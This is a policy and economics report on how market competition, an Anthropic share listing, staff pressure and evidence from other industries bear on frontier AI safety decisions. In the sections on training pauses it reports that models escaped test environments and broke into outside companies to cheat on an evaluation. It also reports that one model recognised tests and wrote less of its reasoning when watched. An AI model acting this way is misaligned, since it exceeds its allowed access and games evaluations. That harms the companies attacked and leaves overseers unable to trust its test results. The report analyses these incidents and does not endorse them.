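Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. They fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, well under the offer price, and then rose on nearly every piece of news. The closing prices below come mostly from a German investment site's article, *Anthropic Aktie*:

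| Date | Event | Closing price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November | First day of trading | $97.17 |
| 27 November | Last trading day before the training delay | $91.88 (up about 11%) |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces the training delay | $106.45 (up 15.9%) |
| 3 December | The US National Security Agency has urged a faster move to quantum-safe encryption | $121.04 (up 8.3%) |
| 4 December | Report that OpenAI missed its revenue targets | $126.00 (up 4%) |

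At $126, Anthropic was worth $1.72 trillion, compared with $965 billion in its private funding round in May.

The rise on 30 November added nearly $200 billion to Anthropic's value on the day it announced that it was delaying its next model for safety reasons. This does not show that investors reward caution, because other news may also have raised the price. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated report, lists the delay as bad news for the shares, and a higher estimate of Anthropic's revenue and its addition to MSCI's stock indexes as good news. Index funds had to buy the shares regardless of the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also mentions weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of how capable its models had become.

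The delay alone should have had little effect on the share price. If it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year, the shares should have lost a little over 1% of their value, or about $14 billion. The loss would be somewhat larger because payments for compute would not be delayed too. An effect that small would be undetectable in a share price that was moving by 4% to 16% a day.

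If investors had believed that the delay would push Anthropic off the frontier, the effect on its share price would have been much easier to see. Index buying could hide a 1% fall, but probably not a 30% one. So investors either didn't expect the delay to do lasting damage or didn't believe that Anthropic was really slowing down. Luria had doubted that the September announcements meant a real slowdown, because no lab had stopped training at that point.

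### Staff who can leave

Employees have a different kind of power, because a developer can't quickly replace people who know how to train frontier models. Anthropic evidently spends a lot to please them. Its third-quarter results included a $2 billion charge for matching donations to charity, more than three times its operating loss for the quarter. A company under tight pressure from investors would have examined that charge early. But matching donations may be an efficient way to pay people who want to give their money away.

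Staff also have a large stake in the share price. Anthropic has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding. At $126 a share, they cover shares worth about $220 billion, before subtracting the cost of exercising them. Employees with millions of dollars in unsold shares have a reason to want fast growth, but once they sell, they can afford to resign on principle.

In the best-known departure of 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the company was acting irresponsibly and that the people building AI believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. The resignation may have led him to publish sooner, but he was also responding to alarming demonstrations of what AI models could do in cyberattacks.

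OpenAI's staff seem to have had a more direct effect. On 28 September the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It probably helped that those researchers still worked there.

Resignations get attention, but they can weaken the pressure inside a company. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers would object to a reckless release, and 100 of them leave in protest. The objectors fall from 30% of the researchers to 22%, and the lab may fill the vacancies with people who wouldn't object. People who leave can still have some influence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told Mills that current employees at the companies have since invited him to give talks on his research.

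Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Coxon spoke at the protest. If safety researchers stop wanting to work at Anthropic, the company will lose a hiring advantage that has offset some of the cost of its caution.

Staff who want to move faster are harder to count, because someone who joins a rival for its bigger training runs has little reason to publish a letter about it. Anthropic may soon learn how many such staff it has, because it is moving model builders to safety work and some of them could get the job they prefer from a competitor.

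OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October shows that management has power too. According to the Associated Press, the company said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and called this a "breach of trust". The three dispute that and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He answered that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

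Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. Either way, the remaining researchers have learned that a disagreement over outside evaluators can end in dismissal. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, OpenAI's staff may be slower to object to the next release than they were in September.

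### What the listing changes

For now, going public has eased investor pressure on Anthropic. It raised more than $100 billion and gave up no control. Some of its new shareholders are index funds, which can't sell in protest. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and *Anthropic Aktie* cites a JPMorgan estimate that funds tracking the index will have to buy about $12.7 billion of its shares.

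The new pressures work more slowly. Anthropic has to report its results every quarter, so outsiders will see any drop in growth within months. Employees can check the value of their shares every day and may blame a delay for a fall in the price, even if it wasn't the cause. Up to 303 million more shares could come onto the market on 15 December, about a quarter of the number that now trade freely.

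On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders have the votes to keep that promise, but doing so will be hardest if revenue stalls while compute payments are rising towards $117 billion a year, because they would then need new investors, who can decline to buy shares. OpenAI could reach that point sooner, since it already loses more than $10 billion a quarter and plans to list its shares in 2027.

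## Competition and safety in other industries

Economists have found mixed effects of competition on safety in older industries. New York garages with more rivals nearby were more likely to pass polluting cars in emissions tests. Fewer patients died in English hospitals after a reform that made the hospitals compete, and American nuclear plants seem to have become no more dangerous when they moved into competitive markets.

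*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) summarises a 2004 argument by the economist Andrei Shleifer, who suggested that competition in developing countries forces firms to bribe officials. If a $1,000 bribe gets an importer out of $5,000 in customs duty, an honest importer has costs $4,000 higher than rivals that pay the bribe. But the honest importer loses only if customers don't care how the goods got through customs and nobody enforces the law. Industries differ a great deal in how much customers care and how strictly the law is enforced.

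### Customers who gain from leniency

New York State licenses private garages to check that cars meet emissions standards. Drivers want to pass, and the harm from a wrongly passed car falls mostly on other people who breathe the exhaust. The state also sets the price of a test, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing their cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and repairs to a single car can bring a garage more than $1,000 a year in gross profit.

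Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million car tests at more than 11,000 garages from 2007 to 2010. They compared garages with different numbers of rivals nearby, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by slightly under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so for each extra rival, a garage passes about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail.

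The study has no direct evidence of cheating, and garages choose where to open, so busy streets may differ from quiet ones in ways the adjustments miss. Leniency still looks like the best explanation. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points, but had almost no effect on cars built since 2001, because a stricter testing rule makes their results harder to fake. Rivals had no such effect on pass rates at garages that test only their owners' fleets, such as police cars, and can't lose customers.

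New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did. Roughly three quarters of new garages closed within two years, so they needed customers urgently and had little business to lose.

Competition explains only part of the problem, though. Earlier studies, mostly of an older kind of test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The effect of each extra rival, one car in a hundred, is small by comparison. Even a garage with no rivals nearby has a reason to pass failing cars, because it wants its customers to come back.

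### What customers can see

Unlike drivers at an emissions test, patients want the safe product. Whether competition helps them seems to depend on what they can observe and what hospitals compete on. England has tried two versions of hospital competition.

In the first, which began in 1991, hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, and the two sides negotiated prices. Buyers had very little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, compared hospitals with more and fewer competitors as the policy changed. By their account, the government promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. They found that competition raised death rates from heart attacks and shortened waiting times. They interpret this as hospitals cutting unmeasured quality to improve waiting times, which everybody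 could see.

In 2006 the government tried again with different rules. It set a fixed price for nearly every procedure and gave patients a choice of five hospitals. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011; final version 2013) compared about 160 hospitals in 2003 and 2007. Quality improved most where patients had real alternatives nearby, as expected if the reform worked. After the reform, a hospital in a market with a 10% lower HHI (the concentration index used earlier for AI developers) had a 2.46% lower heart attack death rate. At the average hospital, that means a fall from 13.2% to about 12.9%. Patients also went home slightly sooner, and spending didn't rise.

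The actual gain was much smaller than this suggests, because concentration fell by only about 2.7% in those four years. By the same estimate, the reform prevented about one death per 1,100 heart attack patients.

The study covers only one year after the full reform. People having heart attacks rarely choose their hospital, so their death rate is only an indirect measure of the quality of care that other patients were choosing. The government also published more information about quality in the same period, so the comparison with the 1990s can't separate the effect of fixed prices from that of better information.

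Still, fixed prices alone can't explain why competition was safe in hospitals, because New York also fixed the price of emissions tests. When firms can't compete on price, they compete harder on whatever else customers notice and want. For hospitals that included patient survival, while for garages it was a pass certificate.

Airline passengers clearly want safety, but they can hardly see it. In a chapter on airline economics, Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality of a flight. A likely reason is that accidents are rare. At three accidents per million departures, an airline with 200,000 departures a year has an accident about every 20 months, and many of those kill nobody. Passengers would need many years of records to notice that one airline was twice as dangerous as another.

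### What an accident costs the firm

A firm may be careful even if its customers can't see how careful it is, because accidents are expensive. Nuclear plant operators, for example, have this reason to be careful even though customers can't tell which reactor their electricity came from and the worst harm from an accident would fall on people living nearby.

Starting in the late 1990s, about half of American nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sell power in competitive markets. *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013), the dissertation that led to the 2014 article *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared 103 reactors using difference-in-differences. For example, if fires fell by 50% at the plants that changed hands and by 10% at the others, the estimated effect of the change of ownership would be only the difference between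 the two declines.

Emergency shutdowns and similar events fell by 17%, fires by 46%, and serious enforcement actions by the regulator by 35%. These estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but Hausman could rule out an increase of more than about 6% in shutdowns or enforcement actions. The plants also ran for more of the year, which gave accidents more time to occur. After adjusting for that, emergency shutdowns fell by 28%, and the result was much less likely to be due to chance.

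Hausman's explanation is that reactors are very cheap to run, so their owners lose a lot of money when they stop. Producing a kilowatt-hour costs about 2.2 cents at a nuclear plant and 4.1 cents at a fossil-fuel steam plant. If the market price is 4.1 cents, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 in profit each day it is shut down. A regulated utility could pass much of that loss on to its customers, but the new owners had to bear it. Maintenance that prevents lost output often reduces danger too.

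Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. They found a much smaller improvement, which was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results give no sign that competition made the plants less safe, which critics of the sales had feared.

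In banking, by contrast, competition seems to have reduced safety, because it left a bank's owners with less to lose. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) seeks to explain why American deposit insurance ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s after working well for about fifty years. Its explanation centers on a bank's charter value, which is what the right to keep operating is worth to the bank's owners. They lose that value if the bank fails.

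Suppose a bank earns $100 million a year from safe loans. Riskier loans would earn $130 million, but with a 5% chance each year that the bank fails and earns nothing. The risky loans raise expected profit by $23.5 million (0.95 × 130 − 100). If the bank's charter is worth $800 million, a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $40 million, so the owners prefer the safe loans. If competition cuts the charter's value to $400 million, the expected loss falls to $20 million, and the owners prefer the risky loans.

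Keeley's data on 85 large American banking companies from 1970 to 1986 support the view that more competition led banks to hold less capital and take more risk. The study's main weakness is that interest rates and regulation also changed a great deal in those years, which makes the effect of competition hard to isolate.

Insured depositors have little reason to avoid risky banks, because they get their money back if the bank fails. The Cato Institute's *Stealing Deposits* studies American states that introduced deposit insurance early in the twentieth century and finds that the insurance made banks riskier because depositors stopped disciplining them.

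Competition might also reduce safety by lowering profits, and airlines provide some evidence of a link between profits and safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and related each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4% fewer accidents, or about 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4. The link also appeared when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it isn't explained only by well-run airlines being both safe and profitable.

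The link was strongest for small airlines, where the same rise in margin was associated with up to a fifth fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect. Rose measured profit, not competition, and the accident data show no increase in risk after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978. So competition may have made some airlines less safe, but not by enough to reverse the long-term improvement.

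A later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. According to BYU, it found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its target, an accident was 7% less likely. One possible reason is that managers close to a target cut small corners to reach it, perhaps without noticing. If so, a company can be most tempted to skimp on safety in a fairly good year.

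### Where frontier AI fits

The cases differ in several ways at once, so no single one settles what competition will do to AI safety:

| Case | Who bears most of the harm | What customers could judge | Price | Safety under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The public | Whether they passed | Fixed | Worse |
| Banks | The deposit insurer | Little, and they had no need to | Increasingly set by the market | Probably worse |
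| Airlines | Passengers | Very little | Free after 1978 | No clear change |
| Nuclear plants | Neighbours | Nothing | Set by the market | The same or better |
| Hospitals, 1990s | Patients | Waiting times | Negotiated | Worse |
| Hospitals, from 2006 | Patients | Waiting times and some quality data | Fixed | Better |

Frontier developers compete more on quality than on price, like the garages and the hospitals after 2006, so competition should improve the kinds of safety that customers notice. Customers are much less likely to notice how a model behaves in rare situations. The risk there is closer to that of the English hospital reform of the 1990s, since a developer could improve a model's speed and coding, which are widely measured, by neglecting unmeasured behavior. Published safety tests such as Gray Swan's may help, as information on hospital quality did, but only for harms that customers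 care about.

A filter against bioweapons is closer to an emissions test, because it protects strangers, but developers face less pressure to weaken it than garages face to pass polluting cars. A driver with a polluting car wants to pass, so a more accurate test makes that driver worse off. Very few AI customers want help with a pathogen. The rest dislike a filter because it sometimes blocks legitimate work, so a more accurate filter gives them less reason to leave. A developer can therefore use research to reduce the business it loses by having a filter, which a garage can't do with an honest test.

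The evidence from garages nonetheless suggests that trouble is likely to start with developers that are trying to catch up, since they are in a similar position to new garages, which were the most responsive to competition. A start-up with few customers and little cash loses less if regulators or lawsuits shut it down. Keeley's argument implies the same thing. A 5% risk of ruin is an expected loss of about $86 billion for Anthropic's owners at its early December value of $1.72 trillion, but only $100 million for the owners of a $2 billion start-up.

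(This gives high profits a second benefit. Besides paying for precautions, they give the owners more to lose.)

Thanassoulis (2022) suggests that competition does not always lead to misconduct. In its model, even a market with many small firms can avoid misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. The emotional response may explain why refusing to build autonomous weapons seems easier for a developer to sustain than paying for the last improvement to a filter, which looks like an ordinary engineering decision.

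AI accidents also stop production less reliably than nuclear ones. A reactor with a fire in its turbine hall has to shut down, whereas a model that has helped a criminal keeps serving its other customers. It stops only if the developer or a government withdraws it, as happened to Claude Fable 5 in June. Hausman notes that competition may not help with dangers unconnected to output, with spent fuel storage and site security as possible examples. Many external safety measures in AI are also unconnected to output. Protecting a model from theft, for instance, does little to keep it running.

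Regulation is the other large difference. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at plants and can order an unsafe reactor to close, so the new owners competed under a minimum safety standard that they couldn't lower. Rose suggests that closer supervision of the largest airlines may explain why their safety didn't vary with profit. Frontier developers face much weaker supervision. Outside evaluators now work inside some labs, but they can't stop a release.

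A rule isn't enough if firms can evade it. New York had rules for its garages and audited every one at least once in 2010, but it revoked or suspended only 175 licences, about 1.5% of the total. The stricter test for newer cars seems to have worked better, because it left garages less to decide. For AI, this is a reason to prefer requirements that an outsider can check, such as whether a filter screens every request, over a general duty to be careful.

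### Harms too large for any firm to pay

The comparison is weakest for catastrophes. Hausman could measure fires and emergency shutdowns but not the probability of a meltdown, and those measures indicate meltdown risk only if plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a very large one. That is plausible for reactors, where safety engineers have studied how small failures lead to large ones. It's much less clear that an AI model that rarely cheats on tasks is also less likely to help someone cause a pandemic or to escape human control.

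Limited liability also caps what a firm can lose. *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking* (Matutes and Vives, 2000) models banks with limited liability whose failure harms society as well as their owners. The best regulation in the model depends partly on how strongly the banks compete. Keeley concludes that fixed-price deposit insurance is "not viable absent regulation".

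Suppose an AI release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion. If the accident bankrupted Anthropic, its shareholders would lose at most 1% of $1.72 trillion, or about $17 billion, so they would count only about a sixth of the danger. The owners of a developer worth $20 billion would count $200 million, which is 0.2% of it. Stronger competition that lowers the value of every developer makes this gap wider. (An accident that might kill the owners too gives them a personal reason for caution, which share prices don't measure.)

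The American nuclear industry has the same problem and deals with it partly by pooling the cost of accidents. Under the 2010 rules Hausman describes, each company had to buy $375 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more, every operator had to pay up to about $112 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. With 104 reactors, the insurance and these payments could cover about $12 billion, and the federal government was responsible for anything beyond that.

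The pool gives each operator a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators set up their own organisation to inspect reactors and share good practice, because they realised an accident at one plant could close them all. Frontier developers might have a similar shared interest, since a disaster caused by one could lead to heavy restrictions on the rest. But foreign rivals could stay out of an AI pool, and it could never pay out more than its members were worth.

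## What developers did when safety was costly

Frontier developers have no insurance pool like the nuclear operators', and until recently almost no laws specified how careful they had to be. They mostly chose for themselves how much to spend on safety. Since 2022, some have held back finished models and paused training, and some, often the same companies, have shortened tests and withdrawn promises.

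### Shorter tests and looser promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in its newest models, down from months for earlier models. A tester of earlier models said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. But an automated test finds only the dangers its designers thought of, so it may not replace two months of people exploring a model.

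The same month, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, the rules by which it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The framework now allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself if a rival releases a model with highly dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards. In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such frameworks compared themselves with rivals in some way: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Google's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats a release as "less likely to materially increase risk" if a public model with the same dangerous ability has weaker safeguards.

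The reasoning behind these clauses is sensible. If a criminal can already get help from one model, blocking the same request in another protects hardly anyone, so the second developer would bear a safety cost for little benefit. This reasoning applies best to misuse, where one model with weak safeguards is enough to enable the harm.

The argument for matching a rival's weaker safeguards works much less well for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. If a chatbot with 10 million users encourages delusions and ChatGPT, with about 1.2 billion, loosens its safeguards to match, the number of people at risk rises about 120-fold. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a developer can tell how dangerous a rival's model is or which safeguards it has. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stronger protection.

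OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival in question. That still lets the least careful developer set the standard. If three developers block 99%, 98% and 60% of dangerous requests, the two careful ones could drop to just above 60%. Standards can also slip gradually. If each round of comparison permits a 5% increase in risk, risk can rise 63% over ten rounds.

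Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave competition as a reason in its framework, though Williams and colleagues suspect it was one. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. Google moved in the other direction. In February 2025 it said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it deleted that line in September.

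Anthropic has loosened its safety policy more than once. The 2023 version let it relax its restrictions in response to a reckless rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The October 2024 version let it do so if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protection, ASL-3, without first fully defining the fourth, despite promising in 2023 to do so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company said its current one does set capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the tests it had also promised, to give early warning that a model was nearing those thresholds, were missing.

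Anthropic feared falling behind, so in the February 2026 rewrite described at the start of this report, it dropped its central promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't ready.

These famous cases may be unusual. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would have missed 70% of the weakenings, wholly or in part, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

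A Claude model did the first round of coding for this study, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The count also seems to leave out revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy, probably including the February 2026 one. A developer can withdraw a promise for reasons other than competition, such as finding that it made the promise before it understood the problem.

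### Models held back and training paused

The earliest delay on record may also be the costliest. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just trained the first Claude. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei chose to keep testing it instead of releasing it, partly because he feared setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME.

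Anthropic never caught up among consumers, where ChatGPT is still far ahead. Among businesses it overtook OpenAI within three years. So a three-month delay did lasting damage in one market and very little in the other. (A start-up that waited in the same way and then failed would be much less famous, so it's risky to generalise from this case.)

In February 2025, Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to run more safety tests. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that safety staff had warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. He ordered the tests even though rivals were hurrying out their own models and Anthropic was closing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion. The tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than staff had feared. Amodei called the decision "painful", but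 Anthropic went on to lead the business market that year.

The restriction of Claude Mythos was more serious. Anthropic held the model back from February to June 2026 because of its hacking ability. In April it gave selected organisations a preview so they could find flaws in their own software. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got hold of the preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Epoch AI judged in June that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Amodei later wrote on X that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

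The restriction began the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A developer can evidently weaken its written policy while becoming more cautious in practice.

Anthropic's sales didn't suffer while it held Mythos back. Revenue grew faster in the second quarter than in the first or third, although Anthropic put no Mythos-class model on general sale until 9 June. Customers kept buying its older models, and the shortage of computing power might have kept Anthropic from serving many more customers anyway. Anthropic may have lost sales later, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed customers in the third quarter and Anthropic's growth slowed. If Mythos had gone on sale in February, Anthropic would have had four more months to win customers before Astra arrived.

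OpenAI's first long pause came after an accident in July 2026, when its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Axios reports that Altman said the breach, the first he had felt "viscerally", forced OpenAI to pause training. Rodriguez instead says that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks, to tighten security and run more tests, because it had found Astra to be extremely good at hacking. Both reasons may have played a part.

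OpenAI released Astra in September, although its testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. According to Rodriguez, Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it.

Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one internal OpenAI benchmark of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the previous model to 3.4% with Astra. If Astra also recognised half of those tests as tests, and behaved perfectly whenever it did, its rate in the other half would be 6.8%, still a large improvement. But the testers worried that nobody could check how a model behaves when it believes it isn't being watched.

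OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the quarter that included both the pause and the release. It had accepted a delay of a few weeks, during which its existing models stayed on sale. Waiting until the testers were satisfied could have taken far longer, since nobody yet knows how to build tests that such a model can't recognise. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra.

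Amodei announced a six-week training delay at Anthropic on 30 November, though no accident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that the delay would be "more than a month", so they had known about most of it for five weeks when the shares rose on 30 November.

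How much this delay slows AI development is disputed. Amodei called it very substantial. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. He adds that the estimate is probably a little too low. The two views are compatible, since a product could reach customers six weeks late while the research behind later models loses only a few days. If so, the delay hurts Anthropic much more than it slows the field, and its main benefit is six weeks of work on security.

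Forecasters expect Anthropic's rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to have the larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, though it looks like the smaller sacrifice. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In Gan's race model, a delay of about that length barely reduces a lab's chance of winning.

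The rule exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company has to check the 14 days.

### Constraint, preference or low cost

A developer might spend little on safety because it is unable to spend more or because it doesn't want to. Redwood Research calls the first kind a "rushed reasonable developer", which takes the risks as seriously as a safety advocate would but believes it can't slow down, perhaps because a dangerous rival is a year behind. In the other situation, "limited political will", the developer puts much less weight on the risks, and people who care more have some power to push it.

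The same uncertainty applies to developers that do bear a cost. They may care a great deal, or the cost may have been smaller than it looked. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Rivals limit a willing developer | Caution grows with the developer's lead and money, cheap and effective measures come first, and the developer wants rules that bind everyone, itself included |
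| The developer cares less about the risk | Caution follows pressure from staff, officials or the press, and takes forms they can see. Money makes little difference |
| The caution cost little | The developer protects the products it sells now, or its rivals take the same precaution at about the same time |

Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits the idea of a developer willing to make sacrifices for safety, within limits. It held the model back when it had a lead of several months, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a lead is what allows a developer to take more precautions. The data-retention rule fits too, because Anthropic softened it within three months after customers restricted their use of Claude.

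Money explains very little about how careful developers were. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Anthropic scored 2.67 out of 4.3, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. Meta, one of the richest developers, scored 1.10, about the same as the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still the top three in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). If a shortage of money had held safety back, Meta and Google should have been the most careful. The index largely grades what companies disclose, so it's a rough guide to safety spending.

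Meta is trying to catch up, which might explain its low score. But Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, when it was the smallest and poorest of the companies building frontier models. The owners' and managers' priorities must account for some of the difference.

The strongest evidence against the "rushed reasonable developer" is that some developers ran models internally without their usual safeguards. Alan Chan, a GovAI researcher whom Gioino quotes, said labs had often left out the safeguards they use on public versions. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic said its models had been running without their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during testing.

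Developers have a reason to switch off safeguards in a hacking test, because they want to know the most a model can do. It's harder to justify a test environment that the models could escape. Securing the environment doesn't delay products or drive away customers, so a developer that wanted more safety and had to choose carefully among safety measures would have done it early. Carelessness explains the insecure environment better than competition does, though people rushed by competition are more careless.

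Zhu's finding about unannounced changes supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. A developer that reluctantly loosens a promise because of its rivals has a good reason to say so, since the admission supports its case for a law, while one that no longer wants to keep the promise has a reason to stay quiet. But a reluctant developer might also stay quiet to avoid upsetting its staff.

OpenAI's pauses are hard to interpret because they came after a public break-in. A company acting under pressure would have paused then, but so would a reasonable developer, because the break-in was new evidence about the danger. In early September, Fortune described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left for a better model.

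Several of these safety costs also did little competitive harm. KTVU lists hacking incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed between late July and mid-September, so OpenAI's main rivals had similar reasons to spend time on security while it paused. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and the delay affected only a training run that nobody outside could see. Scripps News reports that the company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models, which could do it more harm if it lasts.

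No case in this record is a severe test of the selection argument. A severe test would be a developer that bore a large cost alone for several quarters, saw customers leave because of it, and carried on. Anthropic came closest in 2022, but it couldn't know then how much it was giving up.

### Do rivals copy caution?

Amodei's theory is that rivals often adopt a careful developer's costly safety measures, contrary to what the selection argument assumes. His "Race to the Top" covers responsible practices as well as published techniques, and relies on market forces to spread them. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks each of them to tell this to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail," he writes, those companies then become more interested in the practice.

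When one developer makes a safety commitment, a rival can quickly follow. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman promised soon afterwards to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. In November OpenAI named four organisations as evaluators, though it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz praises both commitments but finds that neither company has given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied.

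Safety frameworks spread more slowly. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed within months, but Meta did not publish one until February 2025. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, thirteen more developers, listed in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), promised to publish theirs by February 2025. By October 2025, only seven of the thirteen appeared in GovAI's count of published frameworks. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung were among the six that did not.

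A developer that adopts a precaution bears its cost alone until rivals adopt it too. The growth formula from earlier in this report can be used to estimate the lost sales for a precaution that costs 5% of the price. If customers respond strongly (*b* = 10) and rivals adopt the precaution after three months, the careful developer's sales fall by about 12% relative to theirs. If rivals take 17 months, as Meta did with its framework, they fall by half. If customers respond more slowly (*b* = 2), the losses are about 2% with a three-month delay and 13% with a 17-month delay.

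Developers can also copy each other's looser rules. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause that lets it relax its safeguards if rivals are careless, and by April 2025 all six companies on GovAI's list had a similar provision. Some may have thought of it independently, but these provisions spread at least as fast as the frameworks themselves.

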